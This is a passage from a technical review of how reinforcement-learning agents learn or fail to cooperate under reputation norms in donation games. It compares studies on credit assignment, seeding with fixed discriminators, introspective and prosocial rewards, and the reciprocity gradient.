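If the learner sees both labels, it can distinguish the worse situation that follows refusing. An agent labelled 0 gets no help from a discriminator, so this situation is worth 5 less than the one that follows helping. The update discounts this difference to 4.95 and adds it to the learner's estimated value of helping, which ends up 3.95 higher than its estimate for refusing.

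If the learner sees only its partner's label, the loss of 5 still arrives one round later, but the learner counts it against whatever it does in that round, which may well be helping. Let y be the chance that the learner receives help in the current round, and V the value of the situation it sees next. Then

$$Q(1,\text{help}) - Q(1,\text{refuse}) = (by - c + \gamma V) - (by + \gamma V) = -c.$$

V is the same for both actions because the system draws the next partner at random. The chance y is also the same because it depends on the learner's current label, which its previous action set.

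The learner can avoid this mistake without seeing its own label. Under stern judging, that label follows from its last action and its last partner's label, so a learner that remembered both could work out its own label.

The deduction has a gap because it assumes the learner's behaviour is steady. Suppose the learner has been helping for a while and receiving help in return. Its entry for helping is up to date, but its entry for refusing changes only when it refuses by exploration. If the entry for refusing eventually exceeds the entry for helping, the learner starts to refuse, stops receiving help, and its entry for refusing falls quickly. The entry for helping now changes slowly and still reflects the period when the learner received help, so the learner goes back to helping.

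Geng and colleagues found the same bias in a donation game without labels. A fixed discriminator does to the learner what the learner did to its last partner, so on average the learner is playing against a copy of itself. Their equations then apply, as does their condition that ε must be below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.55 here. At ε = 0.1, their formula implies that the learner would rate helping higher about 98% of the time, provided its initial estimates were optimistic enough. A learner that can't see its own label could therefore settle on helping, but only because its estimates were wrong.

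### Did the 2021 learners see their own labels?

The article describes its learners ambiguously on this point, but the results with fixed agents are more informative. When two of the ten agents were permanent discriminators, the rest learned to discriminate, but they didn't when there was only one.

If the other learners are all defecting, a good label brings help only from the fixed discriminators. That help is worth 5/9 per round with one discriminator and 10/9 with two, or 0.55 and 1.10 after discounting, and helping lowers the helper's own payoff by 1. A learner that credits help correctly should therefore ignore labels with one fixed discriminator and start using them with two, as these learners did. The article also reports that populations of other sizes needed the same 20% share, which equals c/b.

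The bias described above can't explain this result. With two fixed discriminators, only two partners in nine respond to the learner's label, so the effective benefit falls from 5 to 10/9. The bias then persists only if ε is below about 0.05, but Anastassacos and colleagues used 0.1.

So the learners probably did see their own labels, or had equivalent information, and the article's description of their states is probably incomplete. This favours the coordination explanation at b = 5. Once the population had stopped acting on labels, refusing was the better choice for each learner. A cleaner test would put a single learner among fixed discriminators and set ε above 0.55. The learner should still come to prefer helping if it sees its own label, and refusing if it doesn't.

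Even if this is right, the algorithm may still matter, because learners that credit help correctly can differ in how likely they are to reach the tipping share.

### Crediting help to the action that earned it

Smit and Santos built learners that don't see their own labels, and solved the credit problem with a hand-written rule. In their version of the donation game, each encounter has one donor and one recipient, and only the donor acts and gets a new label. When an agent receives help or is refused it, it attributes the result to its own most recent action as a donor.

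For example, suppose an agent helps a good partner and later meets a discriminator who can help it. When the agent helps, it moves its entry for "help a good partner" a tenth of the way towards −1, the cost. When it receives help, it moves the same entry a tenth of the way towards 5, the benefit. If it had refused the good partner, it would have moved its entry for refusing towards 0 on both occasions.

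In this game the method is almost exactly right, because an agent's label doesn't change between its turns as a donor. Apart from errors, its last action as a donor determines how its partner sees it when it is a recipient. Agents are donors and recipients equally often. Among discriminators, the entry for helping a good partner therefore settles around (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and the entry for refusing one settles around 0.

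The method also avoids a difficulty with high discount factors. With γ = 0.99, a cooperating Q-learner's entries are around 400, and the two actions differ by about 4. Errors that affect both entries equally do no harm, but the learner must estimate a difference of about 1% correctly. The learners of Smit and Santos use no discount factor and don't estimate long-run rewards, so the difference between their entries is as large as the entries.

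These learners do not always cooperate under a good norm, so the credit problem cannot be the whole explanation. Smit and Santos were studying fairness between groups, so they divided 50 agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. The learners could treat outsiders differently from members of their own group. Each run lasted 250,000 encounters, so an agent was the donor 5,000 times on average. Smit and Santos set the exploration and learning rates to 0.1 and repeated each run 50 times.

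At b/c = 10, learners under stern judging came close to the level of cooperation that equilibrium analysis predicts. Some other norms that should also support fair cooperation did worse. At lower ratios, the result under stern judging depended heavily on how many agents began with Q-values that made them discriminators. These agents could change their behaviour afterwards, unlike the fixed agents in the 2021 article.

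This is the most direct evidence for a coordination failure, because the starting point alone changed the outcome while the algorithm, norm and payoffs stayed the same. The direction of the effect also fits the theory. If a share x of the other agents are discriminators and the rest ignore labels, one of these learners gains (bx − c)/2 more by helping a good partner than by refusing. This difference is positive when x is above 10% if b/c = 10, but only when x is above 25% if b/c = 4. The real boundary needn't be at exactly these values, because every learner's behaviour changes during the run.

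These learners cooperated at b/c = 10 in runs of about 10,000 encounters each, whereas those of Anastassacos and colleagues reached only 40% cooperation after at least 400,000. Too little training therefore isn't always the reason learners fail to cooperate. But we can't attribute the difference to the credit rule alone, because the experiments also differ in population size, the form of the game and perhaps the initial Q-values.

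### Five hundred learners that see both labels

Chiva Gil (whose paper is a three-page summary of doctoral research) gives each learner both labels, the agent's own and its partner's. A central observer assigns the labels. With 500 Q-learners, the results depend strongly on the norm:

| Norm | Result |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | learners become discriminators and cooperate |
| Simple standing | learners become discriminators and cooperate |
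| Image scoring | collapse into defection |
| Shunning | collapse into defection |
| Everyone bad | collapse into defection |

Under the two successful norms, discriminating and defecting compete at first. Once enough learners discriminate, the rest soon learn to do the same. We would expect this tipping in a stag hunt, and it occurs here even though the agents never copy one another.

The learners failed under shunning even though it has a stable equilibrium in which discriminators help each other about half the time. They probably never get near it. Shunning gives the good label, 1, only to an agent that helps a partner who also has a 1. While learners act roughly at random, they help about half the time, so the number of good labels roughly halves every round. After ten rounds, about one label in a thousand is still good. Learners then hardly ever meet a good partner, so they can't find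 out that helping one would benefit them.

Stern judging needs fewer discriminators than simple standing to tip the population into cooperation. Chiva Gil doesn't explain why, but the incentives suggest a reason. When a share x of the others discriminate, helping a good partner is worth γxb − c under both norms. Helping a bad partner loses only the cost c under simple standing, because the agent is labelled good whether it helps or refuses. Under stern judging, the helper also loses its good label, so the total loss is γxb + c. With b = 5, c = 1, x = 0.25 and γ close to 1, the loss is about 2.25 under stern judging and 1 under simple standing. Learners should therefore learn to refuse bad partners faster under stern judging, and a good label becomes more valuable as more agents refuse bad partners.

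The success under stern judging also counts against explaining the 2021 failure by saying that cooperation depends entirely on a lucky start. If each agent begins with a random rule, labels are worth having only when discriminators outnumber mirror-rule agents by enough, or the reverse. Among ten agents at b = 5, this happens about a quarter of the time. Among 500 agents with the 2021 settings, one group would need a lead of about 112, but chance typically produces a lead of about 16, so large populations should almost never start well. If these 500 learners cooperated anyway, something in the way they learned must have moved them towards the tipping share.

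Chiva Gil compares four learning methods under stern judging, at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8. Online Q-learning updates after each experience. Online SARSA does too, but it values the next situation by the action the agent actually takes there, not the best one. The other two methods collect a batch of experiences first. Average batch Q-learning averages them before updating, while sequential batch Q-learning updates on them one at a time.

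Randomness in the updates made cooperation more likely, which fits the earlier result that sampling noise can move learners out of defection. An effective learning rate that depends on how often the agent has taken an action, as in the sequential version, also made cooperation more likely.

This second effect can be large. Suppose a batch contains 60 refusals and 3 acts of help in the same situation, every experience of a given action points to the same value, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent averages the experiences for each action, both entries move 10% of the way towards the new evidence. If it works through them one at a time, the entry for refusing moves 99.8% of the way and the entry for helping only 27%.

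This could help a population that is sliding into defection. As agents receive less help, their entries for refusing drop almost at once, while their entries for helping fall more slowly. Some learners then return to helping, and if enough of them do so together, a good label becomes worth having. The same bias appears in the hidden-label case, but for learners that see both labels, the mistaken estimates only have to last until enough agents discriminate, because helping then does give the higher payoff.

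The paper doesn't report the learning rate, exploration rate, discount factor, or the benefit used to compare norms. It supports the claim that reputation systems can work for independent learners, but it doesn't show which setting in the 2021 experiment would have had to change for the learners to avoid defection.

### Learners that start from defection

Geng and colleagues report an even more favourable result. They start with 100 Q-learners that all prefer to defect in every situation, and the population still ends up discriminating under image scoring, the norm that failed in Chiva Gil's experiment.

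The settings are b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 64 experiences. The exploration rate falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. Each curve is an average over 100 runs. These settings satisfy the condition for stable cooperation, since γq is about 0.9, well above c/b = 0.2.

The two results are compatible because Geng and colleagues make their agents refuse partners they see as bad, so the agents learn only what to do with partners that appear good. Chiva Gil's learners choose freely in both cases and, as described earlier, image scoring gives them no reason to refuse bad partners. Compulsory refusal removes this problem. The simulation therefore shows that agents can learn to help good partners, as a discriminator does, when the designer makes them refuse bad ones.

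The compulsory refusals also make it much easier to leave defection. At the start ε is 1, so agents ignore their Q-values and help half of the partners that appear good. They refuse every partner they see as bad. A good label is therefore already valuable, although no agent has learned anything yet. In general, if all the other agents prefer to defect and help only by exploration, helping beats refusing by

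$$\gamma q b\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2} - c.$$

At ε = 1 this is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, and it stays positive until ε falls below about 0.44. The learners start with a preference for defection, but early in the run their experience favours helping. If ε falls slowly enough for them to learn from that experience, they can stop defecting without relying on luck.

High exploration supports cooperation here only because agents explore with good partners but must refuse bad ones. Without the compulsory refusals, exploring agents would help both equally often, so a good label would bring no benefit and an agent would lose c by helping, whatever the exploration rate.

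Geng and colleagues instead attribute the escape from defection, in this and their other simulations, to random fluctuations in finite batches. These fluctuations may contribute, but the reputation experiment can't show that they do, because exploration alone could produce the same result. Their stag-hunt simulation is better evidence for the role of fluctuations, since it keeps ε at 0.1 and varies only the batch size.

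Imperfect information matters too, because justified refusals spread bad labels under image scoring. If everyone could read every label, each exploratory refusal would add to the bad labels, and no exploratory help towards bad partners could offset it. The share g of good labels would shrink towards zero, even if every agent wanted to help good partners. With q = 0.9, agents fail to notice one bad label in ten, help the partner, and get a good label for doing so. Setting the share of good labels equal to the chance that an agent helps gives

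$$g = \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\left[1 - q(1-g)\right],$$

which is about 95% at the final exploration rate of 0.01. Missing some labels therefore keeps this population cooperating.

Geng and colleagues also simulated learners under each of the leading eight norms, this time without compulsory refusals. Under each norm, learners that start from unconditional defection can reach that norm's cooperative rule. This result matches Chiva Gil's findings more closely, since the eight include stern judging and simple standing. It is also more relevant to a designer, who can choose a norm but usually can't force agents to refuse. It shows that escape is possible, but not how often to expect it under other settings.

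### Two outcomes from the same settings

In these experiments, populations that cooperate differ from those that don't in their starting point, norm or algorithm. But *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where runs with identical settings end in opposite states.

Their model has 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, each of which plays with its four nearest neighbours. An agent's reputation is a number between 0 and 1, which goes up when it cooperates and down when it defects. Agents don't use reputations to decide whom to help. Instead, the average reputation r of an agent's neighbours changes the reward the agent learns from, which is

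$$(1-r)\times\text{own payoff} + r\times\text{neighbours' average payoff}.$$

An agent therefore learns only from its own payoff when it is surrounded by defectors, and mostly from how well its neighbours do when it is surrounded by reliable cooperators. Each agent sees only how many of itself and its four neighbours are cooperating.

Zhao and colleagues vary a temptation t in a game with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (1, −t, 1 + t, 0), which is a donation game with c = t and b = 1 + t. The population can reach full cooperation at every reputation step they tested when b/c is about 3.4 or more. At lower ratios cooperation breaks down abruptly, though near b/c = 3.1 to 3.2 it can either survive or collapse. With t = 0.47 (b/c ≈ 3.13), one run ended at about 80% cooperation and another at zero.

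Cooperation succeeds or fails locally. By cooperating, an agent gives up c and raises its neighbours' average payoff by b/4. Zhao and colleagues show that cooperating gives the higher reward when

$$r > \frac{4c}{b+4c}.$$

With t = 0.47 the threshold is 0.56. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, an agent needs three cooperating neighbours out of four to reach it. Early in a run, defection spreads almost everywhere. If any surviving clusters of cooperators are large enough, they grow and merge. Otherwise the clusters disappear, and the population stays in defection.

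In runs that end in cooperation, the Q-tables show that learners come to prefer cooperating whenever at least two of the five agents in the neighbourhood are cooperating. In runs that collapse, learners rarely encounter neighbourhoods with three or more cooperators, so many of the Q-table entries for those situations stay close to their random initial values. These learners defect without having had much chance to learn how well cooperation works in a cooperative neighbourhood.

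The runs also develop at very different speeds. In the snapshots at t = 0.47, the failed run has collapsed by 100,000 steps, while the successful one is still developing after tens of millions, so an experimenter who stopped early would have recorded defection in both.

This model is weaker evidence about indirect reciprocity than its title might suggest, because no agent withholds help from another over its reputation. A good reputation therefore doesn't benefit an agent through other agents' choices. Cooperation spreads because agents care about their neighbours' payoffs when those around them have good reputations. The model does show that learners under the same rules can settle into either of two self-sustaining outcomes, and that chance early in a run can decide which.

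No two of the designs differ in only one respect, so comparing their results can't isolate a single cause of the 2021 failure.

| Study | Learners | What each learner sees | How later effects reach an earlier action | Starting point and exploration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 10 | partner's label, and possibly its own | value of the next situation | initial values not given; ε = 0.1 | stern judging: about 10% cooperation at b/c = 5 and 40% at b/c = 10 |
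| Smit and Santos | 50, in two groups | partner's label and whether it is in the same group | agent credits help to its last action as donor | number of initial discriminators varies; exploration 0.1 | stern judging: close to predicted cooperation at b/c = 10, dependent on the start at lower ratios |
| Chiva Gil | 500 | both labels | value of the next situation | not given | cooperation under stern judging and simple standing, defection under three other norms |
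| Geng and colleagues, image scoring | 100 | own label, and partner's with probability 0.9 | value of the next situation | all prefer defection; ε falls from 1 to 0.01 | discrimination, with refusal of bad partners compulsory |
| Geng and colleagues, leading eight | not given | both labels | value of the next situation | all defect | learners can reach the cooperative rule under each norm |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10,000, on a grid | number of cooperators nearby | value of the next situation; reward includes neighbours' payoffs | random; ε = 0.01 in most runs | cooperation or defection under the same settings near b/c = 3.1 to 3.2 |

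## What can steer learning agents to the cooperative equilibrium?

A designer can help learners cooperate without knowing exactly why they defect. One way is to change the partners they meet, so that a good label is worth having from the start. Others are to change the reward they learn from, so that cooperating looks better even while others defect, or to change how they trace a reward back to the action that earned it.

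### Adding agents that never change

Seeding places agents with a fixed strategy among the learners. Anastassacos and colleagues made some agents permanent discriminators and let the rest learn under stern judging for 50,000 episodes, with b/c = 5. Cooperation rose suddenly at about 20% seeds, roughly the share at which an agent gains as much from the seeds' help alone as it gives up to earn a good label.

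In general, that share is c/(γb) of an agent's partners. With γ = 0.99, it would be about 10% at b/c = 10 and about half at b/c = 2, so more agents must be seeded when cooperation is less profitable.

Besides helping more often, the learners learned the discriminator's own rule, because the seeds give the labels a meaning. Seeds help only partners labelled 1, so learners do best by earning a 1, which under stern judging means helping partners labelled 1 and refusing those labelled 0. An agent using the mirror rule, which helps only partners labelled 0, is always labelled 0 itself and gets no help from the seeds, so the mirror rule disappeared in the long run.

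Seeding the population with discriminators encourages cooperation only if the norm lets agents earn a good label by helping. Anastassacos and colleagues repeated the seeding experiment under norm 0, which gives everyone a bad label. Discriminators refuse to help anyone with a bad label, so under this norm they help no one, and adding more of them gives the learners no reason to help.

In theory, the seeds could leave once the learners have become discriminators, because the efficient equilibrium is stable without them. The experiment doesn't test this, since the seeds stay for the whole run.

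### Fewer seeds among agents that imitate

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, use a mathematical model, with no human participants, to study how fixed agents would affect a human population. In the model, 100 agents play the donation game. The adaptive agents, which represent humans, choose between always cooperating, always defecting and discriminating. They copy others who earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random. The mirror rule isn't available, so the fixed agents don't have to establish what the labels mean.

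At b/c = 2, the population mostly defects without seeds. Under stern judging and simple standing, 4–5% of fixed discriminators is enough to bring about high cooperation. At b/c = 1.1 the share is about 15%. (The article prints these thresholds as "0.05%" and "0.15%", but 0.05% of 100 agents would be a twentieth of an agent, so they are evidently fractions.)

This is a much smaller share than the half that Q-learners would need at b/c = 2, probably mainly because imitators can copy the seeds, while the seeds never copy anyone. Suppose five agents are seeds, five others have already become discriminators, and the remaining 90 defect. Under stern judging without errors, a discriminator earns about 0.42 less than a defector. If selection is as strong as in the 2016 model by Santos and colleagues, a defector switches in about 40% of its comparisons with a discriminator, and a discriminator that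 isn't a seed switches in about 60% of its comparisons with a defector. But defectors can copy all ten discriminators, and only five of those can switch to defecting. Discriminators therefore gain about four agents for every three they lose, even though they earn less.

By the same estimate, gains and losses nearly balance when discriminators make up between about 16% and 39% of the population, so the population needs chance and random switching to get through that range. Q-learners don't get this help because they can't copy a seed's rule before it becomes advantageous.

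To test the role of copying, Pires and Santos ran a version in which adaptive agents couldn't imitate the seeds. The seeds had less effect, but cooperation followed the same pattern. They conclude that seeds work both by being copied and by changing the payoffs of the agents they meet.

The seeds' strategy matters as much as their number:

- **Unconditional cooperators** are exploited by defectors. Total cooperation rises because the seeds themselves help, but the adaptive agents cooperate about as much as before.
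- **Unconditional defectors** destroy whatever cooperation exists. Even when the benefit is high, a small fraction of them is enough under every norm in the study.

The second result implies a risk for open platforms, because an attacker can add fixed agents as easily as a designer can.

Pires and Santos also vary how people judge the artificial agents. If discriminating seeds always have a good label, whatever they do, cooperation becomes high even under shunning, where ordinary seeds have little effect. Good labels tend to run out under shunning, but an agent can always regain one by helping one of these seeds. If people always consider the seeds bad, a few seeds can still increase cooperation, but larger numbers reduce it, partly because the seeds refuse to cooperate with one another. At b/c = 5 under stern judging, where the population already cooperates fairly well, adding such seeds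 lowers cooperation.

Outside the model, a permanent good label would also protect an artificial agent that behaved badly. Pires and Santos warn against reading their result as an argument for trusting AI uncritically.

### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need fixed agents. They call it introspection. After each encounter, an agent's reward combines the payoff U that it actually received with the payoff S that it would have received from an agent just like itself:

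$$R = \alpha U + (1-\alpha)S.$$

The agent only imagines meeting itself, so the encounter doesn't change its label. The idea comes from models of assortment, in which agents meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. If an agent had a probability w of meeting a copy of itself, its expected payoff would be a mixture of this form. In a donation game without labels, cooperating would then give a higher payoff than defecting, even among defectors, when wb > c.

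The article defines α inconsistently. In the formula, α is the weight on the actual payoff, so α = 1 means no introspection. But the text describes α as the level of introspection, with a maximum of α = 1, at which the imaginary payoff dominates. The reported results fit the text better. Cooperation is close to 50% at α = 1, whereas without introspection these agents are ordinary Q-learners, which cooperated only about 10% of the time at b/c = 5. The two weights in the formula are therefore probably swapped. The article also puts the peak in cooperation at α = 0.8 in one place and the optimal level of introspection at 0.6 in another.

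Introspection raised cooperation to at most 75%. Agents used one of the two conditional rules almost 90% of the time at α = 0.6, so they had mostly learned to act on labels. But they sometimes split between the discriminator's rule and the mirror rule, and even a small split greatly reduces cooperation. If nine agents are discriminators and one uses the mirror rule, agents help in only 80% of encounters, even without exploration. If two use the mirror rule, agents help in only 64%.

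The definition of S suggests why introspection allows these splits. Suppose the agent uses its current rule in the imaginary encounter and its copy has the same label. A discriminator labelled 1 would help its copy and be helped, so S = b − c = 4. With a label of 0, both would refuse, so S = 0. The discriminator therefore has a reason to keep its label of 1 even if nobody else acts on labels. An agent using the mirror rule has an equally good reason to keep a label of 0.

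To put numbers on this, let w be the weight on the imaginary payoff, and let d be the share of an agent's partners who are discriminators minus the share who use the mirror rule. For a discriminator that can see its own label, helping a good partner beats refusing when

$$\gamma w(b-c) + (1-w)(\gamma b d - c) > 0.$$

The first term is the imaginary reward for keeping a good label. The second is the ordinary incentive, reduced because the actual payoff has less weight. If nobody else acts on labels, d is 0. In that case, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, helping is better than defecting once w exceeds about 0.2, so introspection can make defecting less attractive without any seeds.

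But the same term also makes agents slower to change their rules, because an agent that gives more weight to how it would treat itself has less reason to adopt the labels everyone else uses. With w = 0.4, a discriminator has a reason to switch only when the share of its partners using the mirror rule exceeds the share who are discriminators by about 33 percentage points. With w = 0.6, it is almost indifferent between keeping its rule and switching even if every partner uses the mirror rule.

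This could also account for the 50% at maximum introspection. If each agent settled on one of the two rules regardless of the others, two randomly chosen agents would agree about half the time. Anastassacos and colleagues instead attribute the decline at high levels to noise in the introspective reward, and they ran these experiments for more episodes because the rewards varied more. Both explanations could be true.

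Seeding and introspection work well together because introspection gives agents a reason to use labels, and seeds tip them towards the same meaning. With α = 0.6, seeding 5% of the population was enough to reach at least 90% cooperation at b/c = 5, which is about the maximum possible if agents still explore 10% of the time. The population must have been larger than the usual ten, since 5% of ten is less than one agent.

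### Rewarding agents for their partners' payoffs

Introspection rewards an agent for what its own rule would do to it. A prosocial reward instead makes it care about what its partner actually gets. Peysakhovich and Lerer define the reward as

$$(1-a)\times\text{own payoff} + a\times\text{partner's payoff},$$

where a is the level of prosociality (they write α). An agent with a = 0 is selfish, and one with a = 0.5 cares equally about both payoffs.

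In a two-player stag hunt with payoffs R > T ≥ P > S, raising either player's prosociality provably enlarges the basin of attraction of mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, a player who defects never does worse because its partner cooperates, but a player who cooperates can do much worse if its partner defects.

For example, suppose hunting together pays 2, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. A player with a = 0.5 values each outcome at the average of its own payoff and its partner's, so hunting alone counts as −0.5, and so does foraging while its partner hunts alone. This player should hunt if it thinks its partner is at least 37.5% likely to hunt.

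They also prove that if either player is prosocial enough, the pair can converge only to mutual hunting. The required level of prosociality can be very high, though. In this example, hunting is no better than foraging when the partner forages, for every a below 1, so even a player who cares equally about both payoffs can end up foraging.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea with policy-gradient learners, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to higher rewards. They used a = 0.5. In pairs, making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed cooperation. Larger groups gave mixed results:

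| Game | Effect of prosocial rewards |
|---|---|
| Two-player stag hunt | one prosocial learner is nearly as effective as two |
| Five players, all connected through one central player | making the central player prosocial helps greatly |
| Five players, all connected to each other | one prosocial player has little influence |
| Five-player "weak-link" game, in which the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit | coordination stays poor even if all are prosocial |

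A reputation system with random pairing most resembles the case of five fully connected players, because everyone meets everyone else. A single prosocial agent is therefore unlikely to move the group to the cooperative equilibrium.

Learners are also more likely to cooperate if they can easily discover cooperation by accident. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's games, players can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both players 2 points. Players exploring at random often come across mature plants, so one patient player makes it easier for the other to learn patience. In another game, two players on a grid must step on a moving stag at the same time. The stag chases the nearer player, who is likely to meet it alone while both are still exploring. Making one player prosocial made little difference in this game.

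This reward has a more basic problem in a reputation system, where each encounter is still a donation game. If nobody responds to labels, a prosocial agent values helping at ab − (1 − a)c. With b = 5 and c = 1, this is positive whenever a exceeds 1/6. The agent would then help defectors indefinitely, losing 1 each time, and become the kind of unconditional cooperator that Pires and Santos found ineffective as a seed. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. They add that rewards based on other agents' payoffs can be noisier, which slows learning, and that a selfish reward is better if the partner can't adapt.

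One way to limit exploitation is to make an agent's concern for others depend on their reputations, as in the grid model of Zhao and colleagues. This protects an agent among defectors, but the reward then does little to start cooperation where nobody has a good reputation yet.

### Changing how agents learn from rewards

A designer can also leave the rewards alone and change the learning method, most simply by adjusting its settings. A higher discount factor makes a good label worth more, and smaller batches make it more likely that chance will move a learner out of defection. Geng and colleagues found a related effect in group games on networks, where agents with fewer neighbours collected fewer samples between updates and reached cooperation sooner.

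Another option is to let agents learn about whole strategies instead of separate actions. Geng and colleagues tested this in repeated games between fixed partners, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent chose among 100 strategies, which specified how likely it was to cooperate after its partner had cooperated or defected. The reward for choosing a strategy was its long-run average payoff against the current population, so the agent didn't have to work out which earlier action had caused a later reward. Starting from a random mixture, the population moved first to defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives defection. It ended in a cycle of strategies that kept cooperation close to 100%. This shows that learners can move from defection to cooperation, but the method requires calculating the long-run payoff of every strategy, and the model has no reputation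 labels.

### Tracing an action through other agents' judgements

Lin and colleagues address credit assignment in reputation systems. If you help someone today, that person may rate you well, and a stranger who sees the rating may help you later. Helping you then affects the stranger's own reputation, which affects how others treat the stranger, and so on. The number of such paths from an action to an agent's future payoff grows rapidly, and they call the difficulty of accounting for all of them the influence attribution problem.

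Most reinforcement learners have to infer these effects from the rewards they happen to receive. The reciprocity gradient calculates them instead. It measures how much an agent's total payoff would change if the agent behaved slightly differently.

In the game that Lin and colleagues use, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. Giving an amount h costs the donor ch and benefits the recipient by bh. The recipient then gives the donor a rating between 0 and 1, which becomes part of the donor's public record. Along the shortest path back to the donor, the value of giving slightly more is

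$$b \times \frac{\partial h'}{\partial s} \times \frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma} \times \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial h} \;-\; c.$$

From right to left, the fractions measure how much the rating σ rises when the donor gives more, how much the donor's reputation s rises with that rating, and how much more the next partner gives (h′) when it sees a better reputation. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.2, so with b = 10 and c = 1, each extra unit given brings the donor 10 × 0.2 = 2 and costs 1. The full method also adds up all the longer paths, using automatic differentiation, the same technique used to train neural networks.

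The calculation requires knowing how other agents respond, so the learner trains its own models of their behaviour from the actions and ratings it observes. It then replays recorded sequences of encounters, with the models standing in for the other agents, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total payoff. It later collects new data and repeats the process.

The main test had only three agents: a learner, a permanent defector, and a conditional cooperator that gave more when its own reputation and its recipient's were high. The learner started from random behaviour and had to learn both how much to give and how to rate the others. It earned 99% of what it would have earned by fully cooperating with the cooperator and giving nothing to the defector. In all 20 runs, it learned to treat different partners differently. It did no worse than when the researchers gave it the other agents' true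 response functions.

That test allowed the same agents to meet repeatedly, so an agent could benefit from direct reciprocity as well as reputation. When each donor met each recipient only once per episode, the payoff fell to about 80% of the reference (the article gives both 79% and 80%). The learner usually still gave different amounts to different partners, but it gave everyone the same rating. The part of the gradient that trains ratings was about a fifth as strong as before. For a system meant to support cooperation among strangers, this result is more relevant than the 99% result.

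Lin and colleagues compare their method, the reciprocity gradient, with three standard methods, DPG, DDPG and TD3, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their value from experience. All three learned to treat every partner alike, and reached 69–80% of the reference with repeat meetings and 62–69% without them. The reciprocity gradient beat the best of them by about 19 percentage points with repeat meetings and 11 without. The article is inconsistent about how these methods treated partners. Its main text describes near-zero giving for TD3, while an appendix attributes the results of all three methods to giving nearly everything to everyone.

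The baselines' failure is weaker evidence against ordinary learning than it may seem. Chiva Gil's Q-learners, which could see both labels, learned to discriminate from experience alone. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the network that estimates the value of giving appears to receive the partner's reputation but not the learner's own. If so, it has the same problem as a Q-learner that can't see its own label. The reciprocity gradient avoids this problem because it explicitly calculates how an action affects the learner's reputation. A fairer comparison would also give the baselines their own reputations as input.

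### A best response isn't always cooperation

The reciprocity gradient finds good behaviour for one learner in a population whose strategies don't change. Lin and colleagues state this limit and leave simultaneous learning by all agents out of scope. This limit matters because which equilibrium is reached depends on the behaviour of the whole population.

Among permanent defectors, nobody gives more to an agent with a better reputation. So ∂h′/∂s and the corresponding terms on longer paths are all zero, and the gradient is −c. The learner correctly learns to give nothing. Solving the credit problem therefore doesn't solve the coordination problem, and may even help a learner find the inefficient equilibrium faster if most agents are already there.

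The learner may also exploit a cooperative population. In one test, it played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 5, 1) against two agents that followed stern judging. It earned 3.62 per round, more than the 3 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. It did so by occasionally defecting against partners in good standing, collecting 5 and leaving them with 0 before its reputation suffered.

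A different problem appeared in larger populations, where the learner helped everyone. Against 4 to 29 agents that followed stern judging, this earned it 93–95% of the payoff from full cooperation. Bad reputations were rare, so it would have gained little by discriminating. One agent that helps everyone does no harm, but if many learned to do so, too few would be left to refuse defectors. Unconditional cooperators undermine reputation systems in evolutionary models in the same way.

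### What a designer has to control

The methods ask for different kinds of power over the system.

| Method | Agents the designer must control | What else the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discriminators | about c/b of the population if the rest are Q-learners, possibly far fewer if they imitate | a norm that lets discriminators keep good labels |
| Seeds with permanent good labels | a small share | control of the reputation system, and a way to ensure that the seeds deserve their labels |
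| Introspection | all the learners | access to their rewards, a way to simulate each agent meeting itself, and ideally a few seeds |
| Prosocial rewards | one agent in a pair, more in most larger groups | knowledge of partners' payoffs, and partners that adapt |
| Different learning settings | all the learners | control of training, and enough time for learners to leave defection |
| Reciprocity gradient | one learner | public records of actions and ratings, accurate models of the other agents, and a population that already rewards good reputations |

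As Anastassacos and colleagues point out, a platform operator can probably add software agents easily. But the operator may have no access to the rewards of agents that other people built, in which case seeding the platform with fixed agents is the most practical option. Seeding would be much harder if the fixed agents had to be physical, such as robots.

Someone who controls only one agent has fewer options. In a large population that ignores reputations, one discriminator is not enough to move Q-learners to cooperation, one prosocial agent risks being exploited, and an agent using the reciprocity gradient will learn to defect. To change the outcome, the agent's designer would need to persuade other designers to change their agents too, which is itself a coordination problem.

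## What changes when agents must also learn how to judge each other?

In most of the experiments so far, a central observer assigned every label by one fixed norm. Without that observer, agents have to agree on which actions earn a good label as well as on whom to help based on their labels. Anastassacos and colleagues treat agreeing on how to assign labels as a second coordination problem. It is harder to learn than the first because an agent earns nothing directly by judging others well.

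### Why good judgement is hard to learn

Suppose A refuses to help B, and C has to label A. C's decision affects how much help A will get from others, but barely affects how much C will get. C therefore has little reason to prefer one norm to another, and can learn little from its own rewards about which norm would be best for the group.

Careless judging weakens everyone's incentive to help. Suppose a share m of judges give a 1 for helping a good partner and a 0 for refusing one, while the rest assign labels at random. Helping then raises an agent's chance of a good label by only m. If a share x of the other agents are discriminators and the rest ignore labels, helping a good partner beats refusing by

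$$\gamma x m b - c.$$

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, xm must exceed about 0.2. If half of the agents discriminate and half of the judges are reliable, the product is 0.25, which is just enough. If both shares are 40%, the product is 0.16, and refusing is better.

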